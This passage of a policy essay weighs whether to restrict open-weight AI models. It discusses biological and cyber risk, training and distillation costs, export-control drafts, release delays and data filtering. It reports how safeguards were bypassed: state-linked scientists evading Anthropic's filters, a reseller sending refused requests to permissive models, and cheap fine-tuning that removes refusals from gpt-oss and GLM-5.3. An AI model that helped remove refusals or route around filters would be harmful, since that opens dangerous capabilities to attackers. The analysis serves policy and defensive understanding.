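Without such a trial, the main evidence on current models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon with such potential.

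Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 judgement is a precaution, as Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that the model passes the threshold. It rests partly on written and automated tests. On one set of virology questions, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. These scores call for caution, because the models that Hong and colleagues chose for their strong results on similar tests still gave beginners bad advice.

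For the second judgement, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who worked with the model and rated its help. The biologists' median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. None of the experts rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, overstated what its plans could achieve, and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that the CB-2 decision depends mostly on these weaknesses, which the model showed in the exercises with people.

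One defensive exercise gives more reason for concern. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the general biologists' plans from the specialists', though the specialists scored slightly higher. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. If a model can close most of the gap between generalists and specialists in defence, it might do something similar for attackers, though writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

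In June, Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic considers the remaining CB-1 risk "low, but still not negligible". That assessment depends on filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive, checks on who gets exemptions from them, a quick response when someone finds a way around them, and security against theft of the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5.1, it would have given up nearly all of these protections, and its stated basis for calling the risk low would no longer hold.

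### Scientists who went round the filters

Later in September, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company does not accuse the scientists of intending harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic could not tell which purpose their work served. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a wish to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way".

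Anthropic presents the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers repeatedly evading its controls to get help with sensitive work, and "not of the imminence" of a biological threat from Claude. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The filters confined one researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which in the company's view gave mainly clerical help. In another case, a service that resold access to Claude sent the requests Claude refused to more permissive models from other developers. Its operator was back within days of being banned. Anthropic doesn't name the other models, so the case doesn't prove that open weights were involved. But a capable open model with its refusals removed would serve the same purpose, and no company could withdraw it.

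These users were trained scientists, which fits the view of Filippa Lentzos of King's College London that AI amplifies expertise people already have. Evidence about amateurs is much more limited. Digi24 describes a 2025 case in which police in India suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to learn about making a deadly poison. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

### From gpt-oss to GLM-5.2

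The retraining OpenAI did before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 covered biology as well as hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They trained the larger model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero, and then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser.

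On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below "High".

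Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could do, but they compared it with rivals that had not had the same harmful training. They therefore probably underestimated the rivals, which would make the true addition even smaller. This was a careful use of the marginal-risk test, and the result was reassuring as of August 2025.

Open models have since improved well past that point. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, in overall ability. Anyone can therefore download a model that is probably stronger overall than those in Hong and colleagues' trial. On biology tasks, the safety group SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Repeating OpenAI's study with GLM-5.2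 might well produce a less reassuring result. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions. The model blocked more of them than the other Chinese models in the comparison but far fewer than the American ones, and its answers contained more relevant detail than theirs. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how fully, but it did not check whether the answers were correct, and the trial shows that correctness matters a great deal.

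The American models had their outer filters on, as they do for the public, so the comparison reflects what an ordinary user of each model would encounter. It understates the difference for a determined attacker because anyone running GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals altogether, which is why CAISI calls its results a lower bound. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on other tasks and found that it refused none of those involving dual-use biology. Closed models are also vulnerable. Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of models from xAI and Google, though those companies can fix the weaknesses for all users.

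### If hacking turns out to be manageable

If Lambert is right that open models only speed up familiar kinds of attack, the cyber evidence would support delaying the release of weights by a few months at most, to give defenders a head start. The case for withholding them longer would then depend mainly on the risk of biological weapons, with loss of control as the other possible reason.

The risk of biological weapons is a weaker argument for restricting open weights than the size of the possible disaster suggests, because the people a model can help most are not the ones who gain most from open weights. Scientists in state laboratories can make good use of a model's advice, but they are few, and their governments can find them other models. Publishing weights mainly widens access for everyone else, and the only large trial found at most a modest benefit for beginners. The main concern is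 people with some training but no state backing, whom a closed service might refuse or report. CB-1 describes roughly this group, and no published trial has measured how much a 2026 model helps them.

A restriction based on biological risk would also miss some of the danger. This year scientists used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design working viruses that infect bacteria. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls this a warning sign. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a fairly small model of this kind can be enough, so a rule aimed at the largest general-purpose models might not cover it.

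Restricting open-weight models because of biological risk would also hurt people who have nothing to do with biology. Few programmers or security teams need a model that can advise on biological viruses, but a developer publishes all of a model's weights or none. Unless the developer can keep the dangerous knowledge out during training, withholding the model for this reason also withholds it from a hospital that wants to check its software.

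On a mild reading of the cyber evidence, the case for lasting restriction applies only to models that would give real help with biological weapons once someone had removed their refusals. For those models, the case is strong even if the chance of an attack is small. It is unknown whether GLM-5.2 or its successors are among them. Their general ability makes it plausible, and tests so far show that they answer dangerous questions more readily than closed models do, but not that a person could act on the answers.

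## Who can train a comparable model, and what that implies

Withholding the weights of even a very dangerous model would achieve little if everyone worth worrying about could train an equivalent. Some people think this is more or less the case already, because large companies and governments have the money, chips and engineers to build such models. On this view, keeping one developer's weights private denies them nothing, and the debate is moot.

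Uren, who writes the newsletter Seriously Risky Business and used to work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reached much the same conclusion in June 2026. He called keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argued this because developers had already published good models and were quickly improving them, rather than because many organisations can afford to train them. One of his examples was Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in late January. An independent evaluation found it competitive on structured security tasks with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were only one or two months older, but worse than them at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk. He thinks they should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer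 systems.

Uren was responding to a warning issued on 22 June by the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He takes the agencies to believe that nobody can now limit AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users. They may believe that, but NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) doesn't say so or mention open weights. The agencies predict that AI will change attack and defence more than industry expects, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Their advice to executives, which is good whether or not restriction works, is to install fixes faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, deal with unsupported equipment and rehearse their response to a break-in.

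Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) links the warning to concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may quickly catch up with American AI. Whether they can do so alone depends on what it takes to train a model.

### What a training run costs

The cost of a training run is roughly the number of arithmetic operations it needs, divided by the number a chip can perform in an hour, times the chip's hourly rent. A common rule of thumb is that training takes, for each token of training text, about six operations per weight the model uses. Two of the six are for making a prediction, and four are for working out how to adjust the weights.

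If a chip performs 2×10^18 useful operations an hour and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 2×10^25 operations would take 10 million chip-hours and cost $20 million. A run of 5×10^26 operations would cost $500 million. To finish within 90 days, the smaller run would need about 4,600 chips and the larger one about 116,000.

The assumed speed is optimistic, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their theoretical maximum in the main phase of training. For the Nvidia chip in its calculation, that is roughly 0.5 to 1.25×10^18 operations an hour. The paper also assumes a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. At the fastest speed and lowest rent, the smaller run would cost $24 million and the larger one $600 million. At the slowest speed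 and highest rent, they would cost $112 million and $2.8 billion.

Some well-known open models needed much less. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion weights in use for each token. By the rule of thumb, that comes to about 3×10^24 operations, or $3 million at the optimistic speed and about $17 million at the worst of Denain and Wu's figures. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4×10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed investors in early 2025. The newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are far more capable and probably took considerably more computing, so a few million dollars is too low an estimate of the cost of matching them.

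The final run is also only a small part of the expense. Before it, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data, and trains models that it never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu found that 9.6 percent of that went to final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, 22.6 percent of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3 percent on final runs. At Z.ai's ratio, a developer that spent $20 million on final runs would spend more than $160 million on research computing in total, excluding staff pay.

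A latecomer might need fewer experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### Who has that much money

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A $500 million run would be 1 percent of that. It would be about 5 percent of Anthropic's total expenses for 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about $9.7 billion based on the company's own projections. For a state with a defence budget of $10 billion, the run would cost 5 percent of one year's budget, and a full research programme would cost several times more. Governments spend as much on ships and aircraft.

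Z.ai is better evidence for the third position than any of these larger companies. In the year to mid-2025, it spent about as much on research computing as a large company might spend on a new headquarters, and in August 2026 it published GLM-5.3. Its budget has probably grown since mid-2025 but is still far below OpenAI's.

A criminal group would struggle to train a comparable model and would have little reason to try. Even an unusually successful ransomware gang, taking in $50 million a year, could pay for a $20 million training run but not for the experiments that make such a run likely to succeed. It would also have to recruit researchers who can earn high salaries legally, and rent thousands of chips for three months from a company that might ask what they were for. Each of Epoch's attacks on Firefox cost $1,000. At that price, the same $20 million would pay for 20,000 attacks with a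 model that somebody else had trained.

### What brings the cost down

Kimi K2 shows how better methods can reduce the computation needed for training. It has about a trillion weights, but a built-in selection step selects only 32 billion of them to process each token. If the model had used every weight for every token, training on the same text would have taken about 31 times as many operations.

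Such methods spread quickly. Epoch AI says a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. Knowing that something is possible can persuade a competitor to pursue it.

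The price of computing also falls, and the two savings multiply. Suppose better methods halve the operations needed to reach a given level of ability each year, and the price of an operation falls by 30 percent a year. The $500 million run would then cost $175 million after one year, about $21 million after three and $2.6 million after five. These rates are illustrative, and they apply to reproducing an existing ability. Staying at the frontier doesn't get cheaper, because the leaders use the same savings to train larger models.

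The argument about weights usually depends on the cost of reproducing an existing ability. A model that can build exploits well enough to be dangerous will still be able to do so when better models exist, and by then more organisations will be able to afford to train one like it. So even if criminals can't train such a model now, they may be able to later.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also save money through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so other developers can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights are private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for its own model.

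Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the computing needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and calls its evidence patchy. One open model, Olmo 3, beat the best open models of its size after learning from a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training. Smaller distilled models lose more of the original model's ability. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 71.5 percent of a set of difficult science questions. A model with 32 billion weights trained on R1's answers scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in general use. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns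 to steal AI secrets* (2026).

It is disputed how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June. Anthropic accused people connected to Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, in an attempt to approach the abilities of Mythos Preview. That averages about 26 exchanges a day for each account, no more than a busy customer might have. Only invited organisations could use Mythos Preview in those weeks, so the exchanges were probably with weaker versions of Claude.

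In the state-run Global Times, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a common technique and Anthropic's accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba itself had not responded to the newspaper.

The evidence about Z.ai is also incomplete. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that in June the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond. Testers had earlier noticed that GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this behavior little weight, since it could have come from training on AI-written text from the web.

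On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They claimed that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also objected to the often-quoted $5.6 million training cost for DeepSeek because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but object to its unauthorised use.

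China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and said that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance".

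If the American agencies are right, Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, and American companies could slow them down by limiting who may use the best ones. Limiting access would achieve little if the Chinese ministries are right, which would strengthen the third position, that other developers can train such models anyway. People who attribute China's success mainly to distillation therefore can't easily argue that restriction is pointless because China would train comparable models on its own.

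GLM-5.3 is some evidence that distillation doesn't explain everything. Z.ai presumably had no access to Mythos Preview, yet its model roughly matched it at writing exploits after practising on security tasks. Epoch AI likewise thinks that a model usually has to learn reasoning skills through its own trial and error, and that a developer needs its own computing and equipment for that. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", but that would follow only if they did nothing else. Epoch AI also points out that catching up cheaply leaves a developer better placed to overtake later.

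### Chips and people

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip production is behind. Companies can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about later years.

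Skilled researchers are also scarce. Epoch AI reports that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A government can outbid a university for these researchers but may find it harder to outbid OpenAI.

In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably couldn't fully make up the difference, though it didn't rule it out. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, had recently said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. By June he was promising an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, and another Chinese company, 360 Technology, claimed to have its own version of Mythos. Kimi K3 followed in July and came closer to the best closed models than any open model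 had since 2024, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The shortage of chips and staff hasn't stopped these companies from competing, though it seems to have kept them some months behind the leaders.

### Using a model that somebody else has trained

Once a developer has published a model's weights, others can adapt the model without paying to train it, and adapting it is cheap by comparison. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. Training a model that uses 32 billion weights at a time on that much text takes about 8×10^20 operations, nearly 4,000 times fewer than Kimi K2 needed. That costs less than $800 at $2 an hour and the optimistic speed, and less than $5,000 even at the worst of Denain and Wu's figures.

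| Task | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Final training run of 5×10^26 operations | $500 million |
| Final training run of 2×10^25 operations | $20 million |
| Renting a cluster that can run GLM-5.3, for a year | $260,000 |
| One attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 | $1,000 |
| Further training of a published model on 4 billion tokens | $800 |

The first two rows leave out the costs of experiments, staff and failed runs, and the last leaves out the cost of preparing the data. These omissions hardly matter because the differences between the rows are so large. Thousands of companies, gangs and individuals could afford the last two items, but only a few dozen organisations in the world could seriously consider the first two.

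### Where the argument holds

The argument is persuasive about China. Its government can use strong models from several domestic companies, whether or not those companies publish the weights, and it could pay for its own secret model. Keeping Claude's weights private may deny it at most a few months' advantage. The same is true of large technology companies, and probably of rich states that can buy chips freely.

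The argument is less persuasive for states under sanctions. A government that most chip suppliers are barred from selling to might find it easier to raise $500 million than to obtain 116,000 chips. Published weights could be its quickest way to get a strong model, and withholding them would deny it that option.

An organisation that can train its own model also may not have one ready. It may take a year to train one, or never do it. Vapor Panda may work for the Chinese state, but its hackers relied mostly on DeepSeek, a commercial product that was cheap and available.

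The conclusion does not follow for criminals and small groups. Alibaba and the Chinese government can train a model, but a ransomware gang can't, though it can use a published one for $1,000 an attack. Keeping the weights private therefore limits what the gang can do, unless someone else publishes an equivalent. This is a large gap in the argument because much of the worry about hacking and biological weapons concerns people without state backing, even though they can sometimes misuse closed models too.

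### One release is enough

Uren's version of the argument avoids this gap because it doesn't require criminals to train a model themselves, only that somebody who can train one will publish it. The number of organisations able to train a model then also matters because each of them might release it.

Suppose eight developers can each train a model with a certain dangerous ability, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of publishing the weights within a year. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 83 percent. If one of the eight promised never to publish, that chance would fall only to about 79 percent. Without that promise, it would rise to about 97 percent over two years at the same annual rate.

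A developer deciding alone may reasonably conclude that withholding its model's weights makes little difference. This is the best argument for the third position, and it applies to criminals as much as to states, because a single release makes a model available to everyone.

The calculation assumes that developers decide independently, which they don't. After DeepSeek published R1, several Chinese companies followed, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models, according to Epoch AI. If all eight developers always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 20 percent instead of 83. The real figure depends on how much one company's decision influences the others.

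Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each took the lead among open models within about half a year, so at least two companies routinely publish very capable models. An American company that withholds its own weights therefore can't keep criminals from getting abilities that open models already have. It can still withhold the abilities that only its best model has, which in hacking amounts to a lead of some months. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, frontier AI abilities in general are likely to become widely available and unrestricted within a year.

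### Whether a few developers could agree

Supporters of restriction can argue that the high cost of training makes an agreement more feasible. Training is so expensive that only "a handful of companies and research labs" build the most powerful systems, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. They are mostly in two countries, and they need chips in numbers that are hard to hide. An agreement among eight developers and their governments is much easier to imagine than one among millions of users. If it reduced each developer's chance of publishing a dangerous model within a year from 20 percent to 2 percent, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from 83 percent to 15 percent.

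Developers also change their minds about openness. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones, then reportedly planned to open some of them "eventually". Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was also moving towards closed releases. These were business decisions, and a change in law or in what customers will pay for could alter them again. Proposals in China to limit the export of advanced models suggest that interest in restriction extends beyond the United States.

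An agreement to withhold weights would still face serious obstacles. A company that is behind can win users by giving its model away, and can win more if its competitors have agreed not to. The Trump administration has defended open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), so it is not asking American developers to hold back either. China's Commerce Ministry says it is willing to discuss AI as an equal, but it regards American complaints about distillation as an attempt to protect a monopoly and has threatened countermeasures. It could easily see a request to stop publishing weights the same way.

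An agreement would also become harder to keep as training got cheaper. If 30 developers could train a given model and each had only a 2 percent chance of publishing it within a year, the chance of at least one release would rise back to about 45 percent. The best time to coordinate is therefore soon after a dangerous ability first appears, when few developers have it, but that is also when there is the least evidence of how much harm it would do.

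## What a restriction could achieve in practice

No rule can recall GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public, so a restriction adopted now can only affect models stronger than those already released. It would prevent any harm the added capability would have caused between the day the developer would have released the model and the day someone else releases an equivalent. That period may be short, because a single equivalent release ends it.

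### A ban on publishing, and China's draft

A ban binds only developers that the government can punish. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came from Chinese companies, so an American ban on publishing would not have stopped either. The Chinese government has more influence over what people can download, and in October it proposed using some of that influence.

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 items that would need a licence. The bans would cover technology that uses AI to generate malware and keep changing it, while AI tools for finding vulnerabilities would face restrictions, according to The Indian Express'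 *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Large general-purpose models would need a licence under the draft, although people often call it an export ban.

In ChinaTalk's reading, a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights or other core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use. The Straits Times describes a narrower rule that covers only models trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety.

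These tests are poorly suited to identifying the models that pose a hacking risk. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations, and only four, including Kimi K3, had passed two trillion weights. GLM-5.3, the open model that has worried security researchers most, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so only the top-ten test could catch it. The draft doesn't name a body to do the ranking, which would leave officials a lot of discretion over which models qualify. A developer could avoid the size test by building a model just under the limit.

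The draft would also exempt weights that are already public, which, as ChinaTalk points out, gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rule takes effect. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development, so these exports could go ahead once the company had registered them. If publishing new weights qualifies, the rule would give Beijing a record of releases but prevent few of them.

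The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from "non-state actors or malicious entities" and to keep AI under human control. According to ChinaTalk, another purpose is to protect Chinese companies' trade secrets. A rule that serves both purposes could be strict about protecting secrets but lenient about published models that might help criminals abroad.

The public consultation ran until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). On 17 November, Ding and Anderson still described the plan as a draft. But one part, which requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, has been in force since 16 October. It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as an export under this requirement, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may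 be meant for such cases.

Ding and Anderson also report that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. The draft may have influenced that decision. But Alibaba can also earn more from a model that customers have to rent, and in April, six months before the draft, Epoch AI had seen signs of a move towards closed releases.

A joint American and Chinese ban could hold until training became cheap enough for developers elsewhere. But it would burden people who use open models for ordinary work more than any other measure, because it would withhold even models that nobody had found dangerous.

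### Testing before release

A testing rule would be more selective, stopping only the models that fail. It would also catch developers' honest mistakes. Its weakness so far is timing. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, when the result could still warn defenders but was too late to affect the release. UK AISI and CAISI worked together on Kimi K3 in July, which suggests that governments can share the effort.

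The European Union comes closest to a binding rule. Its AI Act excuses the developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are the same for open and closed models, and the developer doesn't need approval before publishing. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for published weights that would mean little more than taking down the official download page.

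China's draft and California's AI safety law, SB 53, use the same threshold, which is ten times the EU's. The largest Chinese models took about 2×10^25 operations to train, according to ChinaTalk, so they would fall under the EU's duties but below California's threshold. Kimi K2, at about 3×10^24, would fall below both thresholds. The number of operations is a convenient basis for deciding which models to test because developers know it before training ends, but it is a rough guide to hacking ability. GLM-5.3 became good at exploits partly through training on security tasks, and developers could train a smaller model the same way.

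American policy is less settled. The Biden administration used a threshold of 10^26 operations in its 2023 executive order and in a January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration rescinded that May. In August 2026, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. It remains unclear whether the White House's voluntary review of new models covers open weights. Even if it does, it can't restrain developers that decline to take part, and Chinese developers have little reason to submit to an American review.

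A test delays a model's release by some weeks, which burdens the developer and the public far less than a ban would. Errors in testing do more harm than the delay. If the testers fail a harmless model, nobody gets to use it. If they pass a dangerous one because they didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities, the rule makes the release look safer than it is.

### What a delay buys

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, a "trusted access" programme limited the model's most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users (KrASIA, *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*). Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' projects with a GLM model. It claimed its models had found more than 2,400 flaws,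 over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity.

Then it published the weights on very permissive terms. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the licence as MIT, which lets people use, change and resell a work almost without limits. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under plain MIT, but that the full model's licence has an added condition. That condition matters to businesses but would hardly affect criminals.

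How much two weeks can achieve depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose defenders already know of a set of exploitable flaws and fix a tenth of those remaining each month. After four months, 66 percent of the flaws (0.9⁴) would remain, and after seven months, 48 percent would.

Defenders have some of that time even without a delay, because CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier. If defenders use the best closed model throughout those four months, Z.ai's two-week delay extends their head start to four and a half months, and a three-month delay would extend it to seven. The table shows the share of known flaws that would remain when the open model came out, at three rates of repair.

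| Head start for defenders | 5 percent fixed a month | 10 percent fixed a month | 20 percent fixed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, no delay | 81 percent | 66 percent | 41 percent |
| 4½ months, two-week delay | 79 percent | 62 percent | 37 percent |
| 7 months, three-month delay | 70 percent | 48 percent | 21 percent |

Two weeks make little difference at any of these rates, while three months help noticeably but still leave a large share of the flaws unfixed. Fasano and colleagues say that members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. If all 10,000 were exploitable and defenders fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, about 6,600 would be left after four months and 4,800 after seven, so the extra three months would deny attackers about 1,800 of them.

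The example overstates the benefit of delay by assuming that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers introduced five new flaws a month for every 100 present at the start, and defenders found and repaired them at the same rate as the original ones, 83 would remain after four months and 74 after seven. The three extra months would lower the count by nine per 100 original flaws instead of 18. The example may also understate the benefit, because maintainers usually repair the most dangerous flaws first, so the risk may fall faster than the count.

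Each further month of delay also achieves less than the one before. If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month and no new ones appear, they remove ten of the original hundred in the first month, about five in the seventh and about three in the twelfth. The harm from waiting doesn't shrink in the same way, because every month people go without a model they could have used. A delay of a few months is therefore easier to justify than one of several years, at least for hacking. For biological risks, a delay doesn't help much unless somebody uses the time to build defences.

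A delay helps only if two further conditions are met. Defenders must be able to use a comparable model while attackers can't, or nobody finds the flaws any sooner. Other developers must also not publish an equivalent model before the delay ends. If a rival published one month into a three-month delay, defenders in the example would have had five months, and 59 percent of the flaws would remain instead of 48 percent.

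### Refusals in a published model

A developer who wants to publish anyway can try to make the model safer, usually by training it to refuse harmful requests. People with the weights can easily undo that training. Anthropic's researchers largely removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400 of computing, with little loss of ability, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026). Most attackers would not even have to spend that, because several developers had released modified versions within days of the launch, as Kumari reports.

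Refusals still stop people who act on impulse and won't look for a modified copy, and they remain in place on hosting services that run the original version. But a government can't rely on them to make a dangerous model safe enough to publish.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Researchers have tried to build refusals and similar safeguards that survive retraining, but others could consistently undo them with several hundred further adjustments of the weights, often fewer. A model that never learned the dangerous material might be harder to retrain for harmful use.

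### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, with the aim that they would know little about the biology relevant to weapons. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and laboratory methods.

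The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues works in two stages. A program first searches for suspicious terms and passes every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92 percent of the main training text. A small language model then checks the rest and filters out some of those documents. This second stage took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. They also tried a stricter version that discards everything the first stage flags, including much harmless science.

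The filtered models did poorly on the sensitive questions and about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on text about the filtered-out subjects. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had.

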